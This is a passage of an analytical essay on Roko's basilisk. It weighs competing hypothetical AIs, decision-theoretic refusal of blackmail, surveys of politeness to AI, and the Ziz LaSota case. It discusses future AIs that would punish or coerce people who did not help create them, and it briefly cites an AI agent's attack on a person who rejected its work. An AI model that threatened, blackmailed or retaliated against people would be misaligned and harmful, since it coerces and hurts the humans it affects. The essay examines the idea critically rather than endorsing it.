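An old objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could make the same argument. Another LessWrong user raised a similar objection to the basilisk, suggesting that many possible AIs might compete for influence over the people who could create them. Nobody could then make an informed decision to obey one of them, especially since the others would have a reason to punish anyone who did.

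Suppose one possible AI would punish people who refused to donate, and another would punish people who donated. Either punishment would be as bad as losing 1,000,000 units, and a donation costs 100 units.

| Chance of an AI that punishes refusers | Chance of an AI that punishes donors | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
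| 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,100 |

In the first row the two threats cancel, leaving only the cost of the donation, so Clara should refuse. In the second row she should give. With these penalties, a difference of more than one in 10,000 between the two chances makes giving the better choice. The worse the punishments, the smaller the difference needed, so the threats cancel only if the chances are almost exactly equal.

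If Clara had no evidence either way, she could treat punishment for giving and punishment for refusing as equally likely, but she has a little evidence that refusing is riskier. An AI would owe its existence to the people who helped it, so it seems more likely to punish those who refused. Nearly all retellings of the basilisk also have the AI punish refusers, and an AI that imitated its training data would probably imitate that version.

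Competition between projects weakens the reason to comply. If ten equally promising projects would each build an AI that punished its competitors' donors, a donation to one of them would put Clara at risk from the other nine. If each AI instead punished everyone who had not helped it specifically, her donation would reduce her risk by only a tenth.

Better evidence could come from how companies train their systems and whether those systems retaliate against anyone. The attack on Scott Shambaugh is weak evidence because the agent was reacting to someone who had rejected its work, not someone who had ignored a fundraising email. None of this evidence is precise enough to detect a difference of one in 10,000. If Clara followed the formula strictly, she might have to change her mind every time she thought of another possible AI.

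The LessWrong user who takes the threat seriously argues instead that AIs that could compete for influence over the past should also be able to cooperate, because policy-based decision theories are good at solving coordination problems, and that they would gain more by cooperating.

Perhaps they could, but the threat to Clara would depend on what they agreed. If they agreed to spare anyone who had helped any of them, Clara could protect herself by donating to any project, and the threat would be stronger than before. If they agreed to leave humans alone, there would be no threat. The same user considers whether AIs might share a norm against making other minds suffer, but worries that they would exclude humans from it, much as humans exclude animals from their agreements. In 2026, Clara can't find out whether they would reach an agreement, or which one.

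### A policy of refusing threats

A blackmailer who knows that Clara never pays gains nothing by threatening her. Fiona, the imaginary follower of functional decision theory, refuses blackmail for this reason.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of this kind of reasoning, in *Ultimatum Game* (2016), is about sharing money. An experimenter offers two people $10. One, the Proposer, suggests how to split it. If the other, the Responder, accepts, they each get their share. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A Responder who considers only the money she is offered will accept $1, because it is better than nothing, so a Proposer who knows this will keep $9.

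Yudkowsky's solution has the Responder refuse unfair offers some of the time. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives the numbers for a $10 game in which an even split is fair. If the Proposer tries to keep $6, the Responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The Proposer then averages slightly less than $5 ($6 × 5/6), so he would do better offering an even split. Refusing every time would also discourage him, but it would waste more money if he had made an honest mistake about what was fair.

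A Responder can make threats too. If she announces that she will refuse anything below $9, the Proposer could, according to *Ultimatum Game*, offer her $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. She refuses the $1, so she averages $4.50, less than the $5 she could have had by being reasonable.

Blackmail calls for a stricter rule, because a blackmailer has no fair share. If he demands an amount *D*, people pay with probability *y*, and carrying out the threat costs him *c*, his average gain is:

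*y* × *D* − (1 − *y*) × *c*

If a blackmailer demands $1,000 from each person and spends $100 carrying out the threat against each one who refuses, he loses money when fewer than one in 11 pay. A bluffer avoids that expense and profits if anyone pays, so only a rule of never paying leaves him with nothing. An AI that wanted money from frightened people would therefore prefer to bluff.

People sometimes refuse bad offers even when accepting would benefit them. In experiments described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, nobody accepted an offer of zero, and almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected an offer of 30 percent of the money. An AI that had studied human behavior would therefore expect some people to refuse to comply even when complying would leave them better off.

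However, refusing deters only a blackmailer who takes the refusal into account. An AI with a fixed rule or a habit of retaliating might punish Clara anyway. The LessWrong user who takes the basilisk seriously also worries that some people learn about the policy too late, after thinking about the threat at length. Fiona would say that it is never too late because a good predictor would have foreseen the refusal, but this assumes that there is a good predictor.

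No one has yet formally proved that refusing is best in every case. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky called it obvious that people should accept beneficial trades and ignore blackmail, but admitted that a proof would have to wait for a better version of his decision theory. A proof would need a general way to tell a threat from a hard bargain. Even in the $10 game, the fair split does not follow from any basic principle of decision theory. It works because both players are likely to think of it. When they disagree about what is fair, they sometimes both get nothing.

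### Whether records protect people who refuse

A policy of refusing protects Clara only if the AI can tell that she has one. For example, if she had written in 2026 that she never gives in to threats, the AI could read that in 2051 and conclude that a threat would not have changed what she did. In the policy formula, her *e* would be zero, so punishing her would only leave the AI worse off.

Her actual email is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show why she refused. Someone who refused because she didn't believe the threat might have paid if she had found it more convincing.

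A written declaration is also very easy to make, so if the AI spared everyone who had made one, anyone could escape punishment and the threat would raise no money. The AI would have to look for people who had refused even when they suffered for it, such as a shopkeeper who went on defying a protection racket after its members broke his windows, and few people have a record like that.

Declaring a refusal could even backfire. An AI that considers whether a threat could have worked would have a reason to leave Clara alone if it read her declaration, but an AI that punishes every refuser would treat the declaration as evidence against her. Since she doesn't know which kind of AI might read it, she can't tell whether writing it would make her safer.

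### How people have behaved

Surveys about politeness to AI give some idea of whether people change their behavior in case an AI remembers it. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, the site's publisher surveyed 1,028 people in the United States and Britain in December 2024. About half used AI, and around 70 percent of those users were polite to it. Of the polite users, 18 percent in the US and 17 percent in Britain gave a possible AI uprising as their reason.

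That is about 12 percent of all AI users in the survey, but only around 60 people. In each country the two reported reasons, niceness and the uprising, add up to 100 percent, so respondents apparently had to choose between them, and some may have picked the uprising because it was funnier.

A larger share agreed with a vaguer statement. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reports that 39 percent of 2,000 Americans surveyed in June 2024 thought their past behavior toward AI and similar devices would one day "be taken into account somehow". That could mean punishment by a superintelligence or a customer service program keeping records of rude callers. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, so they may not represent the country. Among those who explained why they were polite, 68 percent said it was just how they normally behave.

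People also report more politeness than they show. In a YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, covered in KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*, 43 percent said they regularly used "please" or "thank you". *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified 81.5 percent of 250,000 conversations as blunt, 5.6 percent as polite and 0.4 percent as deferential. The results are not directly comparable because the survey counted people and the study counted conversations, but an AI that read the conversations would find far less courtesy than the survey suggests.

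Some of the best-known remarks on the subject are jokes, or close to it. In April 2025, someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the cost of people saying "please" and "thank you" to chatbots. He answered, "Tens of millions of dollars well spent–you never know" (quoted in Arnet, 2025, *Should You Thank Your AI?*). In a poll of office workers, one person wanted to be "remembered positively when our robot overlords take over", which Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI* attributed to survival humor.

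The closest example of the record-based version is a press release for the singer Grimes's 2018 song "We Appreciate Power", quoted in The Fader's *Grimes returns with new single “We Appreciate Power”* (2018). It told listeners that "the future General AI overlords will see that you've supported their message" and would then be less likely to delete the listeners' offspring. Business Insider attributes the line to her record label and explains that the song is written from the point of view of a pro-AI propaganda group, so the line isn't evidence of what Grimes believed. A log of who played the song would also be poor evidence of support, since critics listened to it too.

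Ziz LaSota, a blogger on the fringes of the community around LessWrong, believed the threat. *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing* (Beam 2025), a New York Times article, reports that she could not stop thinking about the basilisk. On her blog she described becoming convinced that a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

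This is almost the reverse of Roko's threat, in which the AI punished people for doing too little to save the world. LaSota expected punishment for trying to save it. She does not seem to have obeyed either, since in 2017 she was recruiting people to live on boats and work together on saving the world. She also became obsessed with a theory that she took to mean people should never back down from a confrontation, which is a much broader rule than refusing to give in to blackmail.

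Six people connected with LaSota's group or its conflicts later died violently. As of July 2025, prosecutors had suggested that she was the force behind the violence but had not charged her with carrying out any of the killings. Her lawyer in a related Pennsylvania case said she was innocent of the charges there. Beam writes that the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from revenge and mental health problems, so they are weak evidence of how believing in the basilisk affects what people do.

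Saying "please" takes almost no effort, so it doesn't show whether someone is joking or believes they could be punished. Giving away savings or changing careers would be better evidence of belief, but the surveys and press coverage identify no one who paid an AI project because they feared punishment.

### Feigned support

If many people came to expect that an AI would read their records, some would start pretending to support it. They could do this without forging anything, by posting praise under their own names, thanking every chatbot and playing songs they thought the AI would approve of.

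Suppose 10 percent of people sincerely support the AI. Before anyone worries about being watched, 60 percent of supporters and 5 percent of everyone else post praise for it, so someone who posts praise has about a 57 percent chance of being a supporter. Once the threat becomes well known, 90 percent of supporters and 60 percent of everyone else post praise, and that chance falls to about 14 percent. The archive now contains far more praise, but each item is much weaker evidence of sincere support.

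The AI could ignore anything written after the threat became known, when people had a reason to pretend to comply. But the basilisk threat doesn't apply to people who had never heard of the AI, so the earlier, more trustworthy records would mostly describe people it had no grounds to punish.

The AI could instead look for support that required some sacrifice. A $5,000 bank transfer is much harder to fake than a compliment, but people would soon learn the smallest donation that counted. Someone might then send $10 to every project that asked, including projects with opposite aims.

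Insincerity might not matter to an AI that judged people only by results, because an engineer who works on it out of fear can be as useful as one who does so out of devotion. But empty praise does very little to help build an AI, and if praise were enough to avoid punishment, frightened people would have no reason to send money as well.
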